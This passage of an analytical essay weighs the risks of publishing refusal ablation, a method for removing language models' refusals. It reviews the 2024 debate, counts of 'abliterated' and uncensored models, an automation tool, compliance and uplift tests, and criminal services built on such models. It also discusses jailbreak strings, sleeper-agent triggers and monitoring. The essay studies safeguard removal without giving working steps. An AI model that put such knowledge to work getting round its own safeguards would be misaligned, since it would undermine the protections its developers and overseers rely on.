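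The post's second premise is that refusal ablation is simpler and cheaper than fine-tuning but changes nothing important. These two claims seem to conflict. The researchers relied on the method's simplicity and low cost when they described what they had achieved, and on the claim that it changes nothing important when they defended publishing it.

The two claims can both be true if cost and difficulty were not what had been stopping people. Lermen and colleagues had spent less than $200 on computing to fine-tune Llama 2-Chat models, including the one with 70 billion parameters. The $5 figure for refusal ablation on a model of the same size suggests a price up to 40 times lower. Both figures are upper limits, though, so the real ratio could be different, and neither includes the time of the person doing the work. The saving is still less than $200, which could easily determine whether a curious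 teenager tried to remove a model's refusals, but would not determine whether a criminal gang went ahead with a fraud, let alone whether a terrorist group pursued a weapon.

The saving in effort probably matters more than the saving in money. Fine-tuning a model to comply normally requires harmful examples for it to imitate, and Lermen and colleagues had withheld theirs as a precaution. Refusal ablation involves no such training, so withholding examples does not hinder it. This saves a skilled person an afternoon, but an unskilled person might never have finished the job otherwise, and may therefore fall into Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone".

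Commenters discussed the size of the advantage while debating the work's scientific merit. Shah, who had defended the choice of refusal as a target, accepted that the work was not yet close to "doing something useful, beyond what well-tuned baselines can do". Another comment was that somebody who wanted to remove refusals and had no preference about the technique would also try carefully adjusted fine-tuning, and would probably not end up choosing the new method. One reply was that fine-tuning can be laborious and expensive, while the new method was quick and painless. Another was that people had greeted a jailbroken Llama 3 as something effective and new, which would be odd if they already had better tools.

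The sceptics' criticism supported the argument that publication added little risk. If a competent person would choose fine-tuning anyway, the science was less impressive but publication was safer. The enthusiasts' view implied that the work had achieved more and was also more useful to people who wanted to misuse it.

Nanda's comments include evidence both for and against the argument that publication added little risk. He was cautious about claiming lower costs before more benchmarking, and said he would count a new technique as a partial success even if it was a bit worse than fine-tuning. In another reply, he called ease and low cost one of the main selling points of refusal ablation, since it could jailbreak a 70-billion-parameter model in minutes.

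He also gave the example of Simon Lermen, the first author of one of the 2023 fine-tuning studies, who had used refusal ablation on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to produce data for red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it). Lermen knew how to fine-tune such a model, so his choice of refusal ablation is good evidence that it was more convenient. But it is weak evidence about added risk, because he could already have removed the model's refusals by fine-tuning, and he had help from Arditi. A better test would have been someone who had tried and failed to fine-tune a model, but nobody in the discussion described such a person.

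Readers in the same thread adapted the demonstration to a small Llama 3 model, and one ran a quick test suggesting that the alteration did little harm to the quality of the model's text. Another pointed out that the test had compared copies compressed to different degrees, which made the result unreliable. None of this was malicious, but it is an early case of the follow-on work that Shevlane and Dafoe had warned about, so an estimate of added risk based only on the original version of the method is likely to be too low.

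Neither ethics statement distinguishes the gravest kinds of misuse from casual misuse such as harassment. The two claims are mostly compatible for the gravest kinds, where the people involved are determined and an extra $195 or a week's work would not stop them. They are much harder to reconcile for casual misuse, where convenience matters a great deal.

### How much was already public

Much of the comment thread concerned Zou's dispute with the authors over credit, which bears on the second premise. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who had worked with Zou on a 2023 paper about "representation engineering" (their name for reading and changing a model's internal representations), relayed Zou's complaint. Zou said that one section of that paper "shows exactly this", and that a demonstration in the paper's public code repository could already jailbreak a model.

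Arditi replied that his team had read the section carefully beforehand and that it covered making refusals more robust, but not bypassing them. Zou answered that bypassing them only required reversing the intervention, which the public demonstration did. He called the failure to mention such similar work highly unusual. He wrote that knowingly omitting the most closely related experiments is generally considered plagiarism or citation misconduct, but acknowledged that norms for a blog post are weaker.

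Arthur Conmy, who knew all the post's authors but had not worked on the project, thought both sides were assuming bad faith. In his view, the post had handled credit poorly at first and the authors had then corrected this. He thought the plagiarism accusation was wrong, because changing the experimental set-up and extending it to larger models was original work. The authors added a related work section on 28 April, the day after publication. They later removed a note on how to cite the post, to make clear that it was an informal write-up. Nanda agreed on social media that Zou's work was highly relevant and said he would cite it. Hendrycks accepted this as a resolution, provided the coverage was fair.

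The exchange between Hendrycks and Nina Panickssery matters most to the question of risk. Panickssery had supervised the project from which the refusal work grew and later co-authored the paper, so she was not neutral, though she pointed out that she was not in the research group. She had earlier published her own attempt to get round refusals by changing activations, which she believed was the first of its kind, but she said it damaged the model's coherence too much to be useful. She wrote that it is easy to make a model refuse less often but hard to remove refusal altogether without the right technique. Hendrycks replied that the models in his group's paper and demonstration had stayed coherent, and that his group had tried the variation the new post favoured and found no substantial benefit for jailbreaking.

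Nobody in the thread compared the methods on the same models, so the disagreement was not resolved. Panickssery's account seems more convincing on the practical question. Hendrycks named two models, one in the paper and one in the demonstration, whereas the new team had tested 13 models. In the section they added to the post, the authors also reported that the group behind an earlier attempt to steer refusal had found it ineffective on open-ended answers, the kind a misuser wants.

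To defend the work's originality, the authors had to say that earlier versions had not really succeeded in switching refusal off, but they had defended publication by saying that the method was not the first of its kind. The two statements don't contradict each other, because the ethics section cites earlier fine-tuning methods, while the credit dispute concerns earlier methods that change activations. But a stronger defence of originality leaves the authors less able to cite those activation methods as evidence that publication added little risk, so their argument depends more on fine-tuning.

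The dispute does support their argument in another way. Panickssery mentioned that many papers and posts on steering models had appeared at around the same time, some of them about getting round refusals. At least three groups were close to the same result, so one of them would probably have published a working version within a year or so. This is fairly good evidence that the method would have become available anyway, though Shevlane and Dafoe advised against this kind of reasoning.

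Nanda's view of the science may have influenced his view of the risk. He recalled that he had not considered the paper a big deal because, even then, he thought it standard wisdom that a model represents most concepts as single directions. A specialist who finds a result unsurprising is likely to expect that publishing it will change little. That is a reasonable guess about other specialists, but the risk came mainly from people who had never heard of the idea.

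### The benefits that the researchers claimed

In the post, the researchers argued that publication added little risk and gave three reasons to publish. They thought the finding was scientifically important because it added to the evidence that current safety fine-tuning is brittle. They also hoped it would inform future decisions about whether to release the weights of more powerful models, and motivate people to develop more robust safety training.

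The scientific benefit went beyond showing that refusal is brittle, because identifying the single internal pattern it depends on let the researchers study other attacks. Arditi and colleagues reported that certain strings of text, which attackers add to a harmful request to make the model comply, suppress the same pattern. This explains how an existing attack works, which fine-tuning a model to comply would not have done.

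They also hoped to apply the approach to other behaviours that training can instil, including hidden triggers. A "sleeper agent" is a model that behaves normally until a particular cue appears in its input, then does something harmful. The post cites an update from Anthropic's researchers suggesting that a single direction governs this behaviour as well. If that held up generally, someone who suspected that a model had a hidden trigger might be able to find and suppress it. A ban on publishing such techniques would make this protective use harder to develop.

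In the comments, one reader asked whether a developer could detect jailbreak attempts by checking whether a model would have refused without the jailbreak. Arditi answered that with the added strings, the pattern stayed strong while the model processed the harmful request and weakened only just before it began to answer. This suggests that a monitor could detect the request even when the jailbreak succeeded. Another reader proposed training models against the attack, but worried that this would make them harder to interpret. Monitoring helps only a company that runs a model on its own servers, while training against the attack could also help with open-weight models that developers had yet to release.

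The hope that publication would influence release decisions partly conflicts with the claim that it added little risk. The warning was news only to people who had missed the fine-tuning studies, or who had concluded from them that removing safeguards required expertise. The new method could correct that second mistake only by making removal easier for non-experts, which would add risk. The warning's value therefore increases with the added risk, at least to some extent.

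A policymaker can learn from a two-page summary that removing a model's refusals takes no training and costs less than $5, and such a summary doesn't help anyone do it. Other researchers needed more detail to check the claim, but a demonstration that anyone could run went further than was necessary to warn people.

One commenter argued that if a model is powerful enough to be of real help in designing a bioweapon, developers should not train it, or should destroy it once they find out. They should certainly not release it with some mitigations, the commenter wrote, and hope that nobody finds a clever jailbreak. Refusal ablation gave people who already held this view another reason to hold it. Developers who meant to release such a model anyway needed to know how quickly people would remove the safeguards, and how many would do it. In 2024 the researchers could say what removing safeguards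 cost in dollars and report a result on 13 models, but they could only forecast how quickly and how widely people would do it.

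## May 2024 to 2026: how widely the method was used, and what that says about the argument

Refusal ablation became far more popular than Nanda had expected. In a retrospective comment under the original post, he counted about 5,000 models with "abliterated" in their names on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Three had more than 100,000 downloads each. Nanda wrote the comment for the annual review on LessWrong, one of the forums that carried the post. The review covers each year's posts at the end of the following year, so the comment probably dates from the winter of 2025–26.

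### What Nanda got wrong

In 2024 Nanda had expected people who wanted a jailbroken model to fine-tune one and share it. He later wrote, "I was wrong on that one", because there had been real demand for the new method. He guessed that people liked it because it was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, as Arditi and colleagues had claimed, and because others had written good libraries and tutorials for it. He thought this mattered especially to hobbyists with little hardware. In another comment, when he had counted just over 2,000 models, he had admitted that he didn't know why people preferred the method to fine-tuning, but he took their use of it as evidence that it was better in some respect.

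He stood by the rest of his argument and still thought that jailbroken open models would have been available either way. He had hoped the work would make people more aware of how fragile these safeguards are, and thought it probably had, but he didn't know whether anything had changed as a result. He thought the paper's influence on research outweighed its other effects. It had over 400 citations and had inspired at least some work at every leading AI company.

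Nanda's admission and his defence can both be true, because a hobbyist who ablates a model might otherwise have downloaded somebody else's fine-tuned version. The 5,000 models are strong evidence against the claim that people who cared would just fine-tune, but much weaker evidence about what those people would have had without the method. The admission also deserves more trust than the defence, because it counts against Nanda's own decision to publish and he gave no evidence for the defence.

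### Growth that began a year before the post

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to count the uncensored language models on Hugging Face, meaning those without proper safeguards against harmful content. They searched the site for 15 terms such as "uncensored" and for the names of 41 popular models. These searches, with some additions from a directory and existing applications, produced 17,104 candidates.

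Installing and testing every candidate would have taken too long, so the researchers relied mainly on what each model was derived from. Many model pages name the parent model and the training data. The researchers mapped these links and trained a classifier on 2,436 models whose status they had worked out from published descriptions. The classifier was likely to label a model "uncensored" if it had uncensored parents or harmful training data. By July 2025 it had given that label to 11,598 models. The researchers tested a random sample of 84 and judged all of them uncensored.

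The number of new uncensored models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025, which is equivalent to doubling about every five months. If growth was steady, the figure had already reached about 200 a month by April 2024, when the post appeared. We can't tell from these two figures whether growth sped up afterwards. But the post didn't create the demand for unrestricted models, since people had already been making them in growing numbers for a year.

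Some of this growth reflects the growth of Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues cite a total of 700,000 models on the site in June 2024, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) describes 2 million. If both figures cover the same kinds of model, the number of models on the site nearly tripled in just over a year. Unrestricted models could have multiplied without becoming a larger share of the total.

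About three-quarters of the 11,598 were compressed copies, which let a model run on a smaller machine. Lin and colleagues traced 1,620 of the others to training or fine-tuning, 744 to merging existing models and 548 to refusal ablation. Fine-tuned models outnumbered ablated ones by about three to one. That ratio understates how popular refusal ablation had become by 2025, because fine-tuning had been in use for at least a year longer and some of the merged models were made from ablated ones. Still, many people were willing and able to fine-tune, which was an assumption of the 2024 argument.

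Fine-tuning was also getting easier. Of the 562 fine-tuned models whose pages specified a technique, 523 used a kind that needs less computing power because it adjusts only a small part of the model. The pages of 451 models mentioned tools that save time or computing power. If nobody had published refusal ablation, some hobbyists who couldn't fine-tune a model in 2024 could probably have done so a year later. Marginal risk is judged against what people could have done without the publication, so the publication's effect shrank over time.

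Without ablation, people could have used fine-tuned models instead, and these were no more restricted in the sample that Lin and colleagues tested. The fine-tuned models answered about 78% of harmful prompts without a stock refusal phrase, compared with 68% for ablated ones.

The study also supports Nanda's guess about libraries and tutorials. The pages of 180 ablated models, a third of the total, credited a ready-made script, and they named only six scripts in all. A few people had turned the published finding into tools that many others could use, as Shevlane and Dafoe had warned.

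The study's total of about 180 million downloads is a poor measure of how many safeguards people removed, because its broad definition of "uncensored" includes models that never had any. The most downloaded model, with nearly 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that its developer released without moderation. The ten most downloaded of the 11,598 models account for about 85 million downloads, nearly half the total. They include several other models in the form their developers released them, such as the GPT-Neo models. Much of the total comes from ordinary use of base models rather than from people seeking out jailbroken ones.

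Lin and colleagues also date the first 36 uncensored models to 2 March 2022. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* explains that Hugging Face began recording creation dates on that day and gave every older model the same date, so the date is an artefact. The error doesn't affect the figures from April 2023 onwards.

### What automation added

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) used a narrower definition. The AI security company looked for models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed, and counted these originals separately from their copies. It searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through all uploads from 15 prolific producers. Using a language model to sort the 17,727 candidates, it identified 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies from January 2024 to early March 2026, along with smaller numbers of merged models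 and harmful datasets.

In late 2025 a programmer released a tool that automates refusal ablation. Until then, according to 10a Labs, removing a model's safeguards had required a working knowledge of how language models function internally. Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month, or 3.8 times as many, in the four and a half months after it.

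The output for November 2025 is the best evidence against the 2024 argument. If everyone who wanted a model without refusals would have fine-tuned one anyway, an easier method should mostly have replaced fine-tuning, and the total should have stayed about the same. That month the tool accounted for 132 originals, or 55.5% of the total. Other methods produced about 106, more than the earlier monthly average for all methods together. The tool seems to have added to the supply without replacing much of it.

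The number of producers rose too, from roughly 640 to at least 1,055. An average of about 29 new producers appeared each month before the tool came out, and about 92 a month appeared afterward. Many were probably in what Shevlane and Dafoe called the "Goldilocks zone", able to use a method that they could not have invented. Some may instead have been experienced people with new accounts, or people who had previously kept their models private. About 49% of the tool's users published only one model, compared with 69–75% of people who used fine-tuning methods.

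The 3.8-fold figure probably overstates the tool's effect somewhat. It compares the new rate with an average over 22 months, and if output was already rising in 2025, part of the increase would have happened anyway. 10a Labs also counted only models that were still online when it collected the data. Older models have had more time to disappear, so the counts for the early months are too low. In addition, 21% of the originals carried no sign of the method used. Some of the 106 that seem to have come from other methods in November may have come from the tool, in which case it replaced more of the older work than it appears. These problems are unlikely to explain why the tool's share of new models rose from zero to more than half within weeks.

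Automation also had a different effect from the April 2024 publication. Refusal ablation had been public for about a year and a half before the tool appeared, and for most of that time output by all methods together averaged fewer than 100 originals a month. Even with the published finding, its demonstration code and the scripts that others wrote, many people were evidently still unable or unwilling to remove a model's safeguards. The easier tool then led hundreds of them to do so. Arditi and colleagues did not write the tool, but its author could hardly have automated the method in 2025 if no one had made it public by then.

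The new supply was also rather repetitive. Four model families (Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Mistral's models) account for roughly four-fifths of the models whose origin 10a Labs could identify. Someone who wants an unrestricted Llama gains little when the number of available versions rises from 20 to 60. Yet one producer used the tool on 72 different families in 79 days. Some of those models were probably too obscure for anyone to have fine-tuned, so without the tool their users might have had no unrestricted version.

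### The models that applications use

Applications are a better guide to demand than uploads, because an uploaded model has no effect until someone runs it. 10a Labs searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended an uncensored model. It classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious.

Programmers were creating about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024, and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began to accelerate in mid-2025, several months before the automated tool came out, so the tool can't have started the acceleration. 10a Labs thinks easier distribution was responsible. A registry of ready-to-run models was maturing around that time, and 43% of the applications mention it in their documentation, while only 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. This explanation is plausible, but it depends mostly on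 timing. Hobbyists may simply have been building more AI applications of every kind.

If 10a Labs is right, the obstacle for application developers was getting a model to run, and they already had enough unrestricted models to choose from. That would support the 2024 argument, since an easier way to make such models would have solved a problem that few developers had.

One family of models, Dolphin, powers 499 of the applications, or 30%. Dolphin is older than refusal ablation. Its creator, Eric Hartford, wrote on his website that he and a team of volunteers made the first version using about 4.5 million training examples with answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They filtered out refusals and evasive answers so that the model would never learn to refuse.

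In December 2023 Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, one of the strongest open-weight models of the time. About a week later, the news site DailyAI reported that Hartford had trained Mixtral's base model on a dataset "with all alignment stripped out" and published the result. This was four months before the refusal post. One motivated person had supplied everyone else, almost exactly as Nanda's argument predicted. Hartford had also quickly turned a base model into a helpful assistant without refusals, which strengthens the original post's point about base models.

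The work needed far more resources than refusal ablation does. Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, the page for a later release, lists sponsors who lent the project a total of 40 data-centre GPUs. It also credits a grant from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz with making the first Dolphin possible. Few hobbyists could have raised such support, but the users of 499 applications did not need to because Hartford and his collaborators had already done the work.

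Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned a Dolphin edition that was made by combining fine-tuning with a newer technique related to refusal ablation. 10a Labs found 77 applications that used either this edition or Venice's own service. Without this edition, the Dolphin family would still power about 26% of the applications, even if all 77 were among the 499 and none of them would have used an older Dolphin instead.

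Lin and colleagues found a similar preference for older models among commercial services. They identified the models behind 52 web applications, most of which offered erotic role-play or uncensored chat. The most common model, used by 18 services, was a derivative of Llama 2, which Meta had released in July 2023. Six services used a Dolphin version of Mixtral. The operators apparently saw little need for newer models.

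10a Labs attributes Dolphin's 30% share mainly to its default availability in the registry, so the figure doesn't show that developers compared Dolphin with ablated models and preferred it. Counting applications also gives an abandoned weekend project the same weight as a popular program. Dolphin powers over four times as many applications as the 109 that use another producer's models, but those 109 have about 37% of the GitHub stars given to all 1,643 applications.

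Dolphin is also an imperfect substitute for an ablated model, because it was trained differently and has different strengths and weaknesses. Someone who likes Meta's or Alibaba's official assistant and only wants it to stop refusing will get closer to that with refusal ablation.

### Uploads, downloads and people

Many of the 5,000 models that Nanda counted are copies, so the count overstates how many times people removed a model's safeguards. 10a Labs found that people repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times. If that ratio applies here, the 5,000 include about 1,500 originals. By the same ratio, the 548 ablated models that Lin and colleagues found would have had about 1,300 copies, for a total of about 1,900, close to Nanda's earlier count of just over 2,000. The figures are reasonably consistent, but they depend on labels that producers choose, and a search for "abliterated" misses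 any ablated model with a different name.

Keyword searches also cause problems for the larger studies. Both would miss an unrestricted model with an innocent name and an empty description. Such searches also bring in a lot of irrelevant material: 10a Labs' classifier rejected 30% of the candidates as false matches. 10a Labs did not have people check the classifier's decisions and did not measure its error rate. Lin and colleagues did test some of their results, but their wider definition lets in many models that nobody altered. They found 872 new models for March 2025. If about a quarter of these were not compressed copies, that is about 220, more than twice the monthly average that 10a Labs reported for originals before the tool. Most of these numbers are good enough to show a trend and its rough size, but not to support fine comparisons.

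Downloads are an even looser measure of how many people use a model. One person can download the same file repeatedly, and an automated system can do so every time it restarts. But one download can also supply an application with thousands of users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), written with access to Hugging Face's internal records, notes that the public figures are less precise than the internal ones, from which the company has removed duplicates.

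Despite these problems, download counts give a rough sense of scale. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models and counted over 3 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026, an average of about 2 million each. Only three of the 5,000 ablated models had passed 100,000 downloads when Nanda wrote. Refusal ablation was popular among people who alter models, but the typical ablated model had a small audience compared with open models generally.

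More importantly, neither study has a control group. Everyone on the internet could read the April 2024 post at once, so no similar population lacked access to the method. 10a Labs' data begin only four months before the post, too short a period to establish an earlier trend.

A better test would compare how long unrestricted versions of new models took to appear before and after April 2024. If the post made these versions more available, the delay should have fallen, especially for obscure models and those without a public base model. Hugging Face's records could support such a study, at least for models that are still online. Without one, any estimate of what would have happened if the post had not been published depends on judgement.

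### What would have existed anyway

Even without refusal ablation, people could very likely (perhaps 95% or more) have downloaded unrestricted versions of the leading open models. Hartford's uncensored Mixtral took about a week. Fine-tuners had uploaded well over a thousand uncensored models by July 2025, their tools were improving, and interest was concentrated on a few model families. This would be wrong only if nobody able to fine-tune a popular model had made an uncensored version, and people did make them in 2023.

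Takedowns by hosting sites would probably have made little difference, because copies spread so widely. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models on Hugging Face had reached at least one of five other platforms. Three accounts made about half of the copies that 10a Labs counted. One of those accounts later disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies, but 10a Labs reports that versions of the same models remain available from others. A fine-tuned model would have been just as easy to copy as an ablated one.

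The odds that someone would have removed refusals by fine-tuning are much lower for less popular models, and nobody has measured them. Fine-tuning takes enough effort that a person needs some reason to choose a particular model. With an automated tool, a producer can work through dozens of model families in a few months without needing a reason to choose each one. Many of the resulting models may have hardly any users, so their absence would often have gone unnoticed. It could matter more for a small specialised model with detailed knowledge of a dangerous subject, since a general model without refusals would not replace it.

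Producers published about 1,520 originals in the four and a half months after the tool came out. At the earlier rate, they would have published about 400. The difference of about 1,120 is a rough estimate of what automation added, and it is almost a third of all the originals in 10a Labs' data. It is probably an upper estimate of the tool's effect, because some growth would have happened without it. The estimate leaves out any models that people made by refusal ablation before November 2025 and would not have made by fine-tuning.

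Publication in April 2024 accounts for only part of this, because at least three groups had been working on closely related methods. If one of them had instead published a working version a year later, hobbyists would have had about half a year with it before November 2025, and the automated tool might have appeared in 2026. On this assumption, the decision to publish brought forward a wave of uploads by up to a year. The whole wave would be attributable to that decision if no other group had published, which seems unlikely.

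Publication probably increased the number of unrestricted models by a much larger proportion than the number of people with access to one. Most people who downloaded an ablated Llama could have downloaded a fine-tuned one, and many users of uncensored applications never chose a model at all. Nanda therefore seems to have been wrong about what people would do but largely right about what they could have got without the method. Publication made the most difference to people who wanted a particular model that no one had fine-tuned to remove refusals, and to people who would have given up after a short search. The second group is probably mostly casual users, since a determined person who searched for an unrestricted model at any time after 2023 would have found one.

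## 2025 and 2026: evidence of harm from models without safeguards

Researchers know much more about how people make and share unrestricted models than about the damage those models do. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested what the models would answer, and two looked for malicious services built on them. None counted victims or estimated how many crimes would have failed without a model.

Harm is hard to measure because a model's answer alone doesn't cause it. Suppose a man asks a model to write a fraudulent email to pensioners. If the model complies, the email may be no better than one he could have copied from a website, in which case the model has given him no uplift. Even a better email does no damage until he sends it and somebody falls for it. A test that records only whether the model complied can't distinguish these outcomes.

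### What the compliance tests measured

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) tested 20 modified models from Hugging Face and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests. Nearly all were plain requests, with no attempt to trick the model. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. For requests for harmful instructions, such as phishing scripts, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%.

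OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether the model had complied in each answer. On a sample of 300 answers, it agreed with Sokhansanj 99.7% of the time, so misclassified answers are very unlikely to explain a gap of 60 percentage points. The result is good evidence that people who download a model labelled "uncensored" or "abliterated" usually get one that matches the label.

It is much weaker evidence of danger. Partial answers counted as compliance, and GPT-5 judged whether a model had complied, not whether its instructions would work. The requests also varied greatly in seriousness, from how to make methamphetamine at home to a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Such a poem conflicts with Chinese content rules but would endanger nobody in most countries.

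The five unmodified models were also an imperfect comparison group, because some of the 20 modified models were made from other models. One of the five, a DeepSeek model, already complied with 39% of the requests without modification.

Lin and colleagues also scored how harmful the answers were. They put 55 harmful questions to 84 uncensored models and 22 ordinary ones, and had two language models rate the answers from 1 to 5. The uncensored models averaged above 4 and the ordinary ones below 2. The language models could rate what an answer contained, but they couldn't test whether instructions for a weapon would work. Ratings can also depend heavily on the judge. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), one automatic classifier rated 75.1% of the ablated models' non-refusing answers as harmful, and another rated 55.8% as harmful.

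### Ablated models compared with fine-tuned ones

All these tests compare unrestricted models with ordinary ones. Arditi and colleagues argued in April 2024 that publishing ablation added little risk because people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning. Few studies have tested whether ablated models are more dangerous than fine-tuned ones.

Sokhansanj's sample doesn't isolate the effect of refusal ablation. Fifteen of the 20 modified models have "abliterated" in their names, but the makers of several had also fine-tuned them. Some of the models with both changes were among the most compliant, and the most compliant of all was a merge of existing models.

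Lin and colleagues tested 12 fine-tuned models and 12 ablated ones. The fine-tuned models answered more often, but so had their parent models, which answered 20.6% of the questions without a stock refusal phrase, compared with 12.5% for the parents of the ablated models. Fine-tuning raised this rate by 57 percentage points and ablation by 56. The answers were also about equally harmful. One of the two judges gave the fine-tuned models an average harmfulness score of 4.43 and the ablated models 4.32, and the other gave both groups 4.40.

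The two methods seem to produce models that are about equally harmful to have in circulation. But 12 models of each kind is a small sample, and the two groups were made from different parent models, so some of the similarity may be due to chance.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) used a better design, removing refusals from the same models by both methods. They worked with Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 families. They estimated each model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying the share of dangerous requests it complies with by its score on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge in biology, chemistry or computer security.

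A hypothetical model that gets 60% of the test questions right and complies with 10% of dangerous requests has an estimated capability of 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06. If somebody removes its refusals and it then complies with 90%, the estimate rises to 0.54, although the model still gets 60% of the questions right. Dombrowski and colleagues call the difference, here 0.48, the "safety gap".

They found that ablated models gave better answers to harmless questions than fine-tuned ones did. Publishing the method could therefore have added to harm even among people who knew how to fine-tune, since an offender would also prefer the more competent assistant. But the finding doesn't show that ablated models gave better answers to dangerous questions, and the quality of a fine-tuned model depends a good deal on who fine-tuned it and how.

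The multiplied estimate is also only a proxy, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. A model could do well on the knowledge test and still give poor practical instructions. They would have preferred to use realistic dangerous questions and mark the model's responses against expert answers, but they knew of no such collection and thought that publishing one could itself be a serious security risk. Safety researchers who want to measure uplift therefore face much the same problem as the researchers who published refusal ablation, in that what they publish could be misused.

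On this evidence, one person could probably do about as much harm with an ablated model as with a fine-tuned version of the same model. If so, publishing refusal ablation could have increased harm mainly by giving more people access to unrestricted models, or by making more kinds of unrestricted model available.

### Services for criminals

Lin and colleagues traced 52 web applications to uncensored models. Ten offered help with hacking or malicious code, 37 offered erotic role-play and eight offered erotic storytelling, with some overlap. The researchers class all of these as malicious services, a very broad use of the word, because sexual fiction for adults is legal in many countries.

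Muah.AI, a service with over 14,000 active users, reportedly offered role-play prompts associated with child sexual abuse. Its rules forbid such prompts and it had begun to remove them, but Lin and colleagues found that users were disguising new ones to evade the rules. The researchers traced the service's unrestricted models to two versions of Eric Hartford's fine-tuned Dolphin, so the people who misused the service did not need refusal ablation.

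The researchers also searched three underground forums and found 32 listings that involved uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for the criminal chatbots on sale. The listings show that offenders were interested in these models and willing to teach one another, but not how many people bought or built anything, or whether it helped them commit a crime.

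Some sellers claimed that their product ran on GPT-J-6B, an old base model with no safety training. One such product, WormGPT, was on sale in 2023, before anyone had published refusal ablation. This supports the point about base models in the original forum post. A base model is awkward for a beginner to use directly, but a seller can build it into an easier application. However, sellers of criminal software have good reason to exaggerate, and a product that ran on a model this weak may not have been much use.

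10a Labs reported far more malicious software. It classed 411 of its 1,643 GitHub applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, judging that their makers had designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous and none as harmless, although 16% of all the applications process documents.

Lin and colleagues reached a very different figure for the same website. Two security professionals reviewed 229 applications by hand and judged that most had benign purposes. They classed 14 (6%) as malicious, all of them for erotic role-play or storytelling.

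Part of the difference comes from the samples and definitions. 10a Labs counted 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators, and a tool that looks for weaknesses in a network is useful to both defenders and attackers. 10a Labs also classified applications automatically, and nobody had verified the results. The manual review is more trustworthy for the applications it covered, but it covered far fewer. The 25% is best read as a rough estimate under a broad definition, and the true share could be much lower.

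Neither count measures use. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 GitHub stars, an average of seven each, so most had attracted little attention. The counts could include malware generators that harmed nobody because nobody used them. Neither study would have found a private program, and a single competent gang could do a great deal of damage with one.

### A test of help for terrorists

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) describes a test that tried to measure uplift as well as compliance. The London-based non-profit put almost 2,500 prompts drawn from terrorist uses of AI to 27 models, including two open models whose refusals had been ablated. Each prompt was a single question in English with no follow-up. The organisation judged that about a third of the answers gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds.

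Full refusals made up 57% of the answers, and about a tenth of the answers neither refused outright nor gave usable help. That tenth would look dangerous in a test that only counted refusals. Some apparent refusals were also dangerous, because 15% of the answers began by refusing and then supplied the content.

The two ablated models complied with 89% and 100% of the requests, but the ordinary models were also a poor barrier. Two of Mistral's models ranked alongside the ablated ones among the worst four. Adding a claim that the same request was for research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Someone planning an attack could therefore have got a good deal of help from an unaltered model by lying about their reasons.

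This reduces the risk that refusal ablation could add, though not to zero. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives or guns, so an attacker who wanted a bomb would have gained more from a model without refusals than one who wanted a knife or a gun.

The 89% and 100% compliance rates also don't measure how useful the answers were, and two models are too few to represent thousands. The organisation compared the two models with ordinary models rather than fine-tuned ones, so the test can't show whether publishing refusal ablation added to the risk.

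Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor, because it asked each question once and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of terrorist use on its list. That description is fair for the help a persistent user could get, since he could rephrase a refused question or ask for more detail. The test doesn't show a minimum level of harm, because nobody acted on the answers. Models might also refuse more often or give less useful help with the untested kinds of use.

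The organisation also keeps a record of attacks and plots, which lists over 30 publicly known cases of terrorist, extremist or mass violence in which AI gave practical help, and links them to more than 70 deaths. This is the closest this evidence comes to a count of harm. But the cases involve at least 11 AI tools, and the total does not distinguish models without safeguards from ordinary chatbots. A link to a death also doesn't mean that the attacker would have failed without the AI. Even if the attacker would have failed, an investigator would still need to know which model he used, how somebody had removed its refusals, and whether he could have found another.

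### How rising capability changes the argument

In their 2024 paper, Arditi and colleagues described the current risk of misuse as relatively low and warned that this could change. The best direct evidence about what people can do with a model's help comes from a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. Novices attempted laboratory work in biology, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. Those with the models were not significantly more likely to complete the whole series of tasks. Open models from April 2024 were much weaker than the best models of mid-2025, so the trial supports the judgement that the risk in biology was low when Arditi and colleagues published. It doesn't rule out a modest benefit, and it doesn't show what novices could do with the models of late 2026.

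The answer might be different for computer crime, where the offender needs no laboratory and the model can do much of the work itself. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed Kimi K3, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published later that month. In a test that divided a complete cyberattack into 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American systems, which were closed, reached step 28.5.

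The evaluators also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Removing its refusals would therefore have given an attacker little extra help with that task. Refusal ablation can add risk only where the original model would have refused, so it adds less risk to a model that was poorly trained to refuse.

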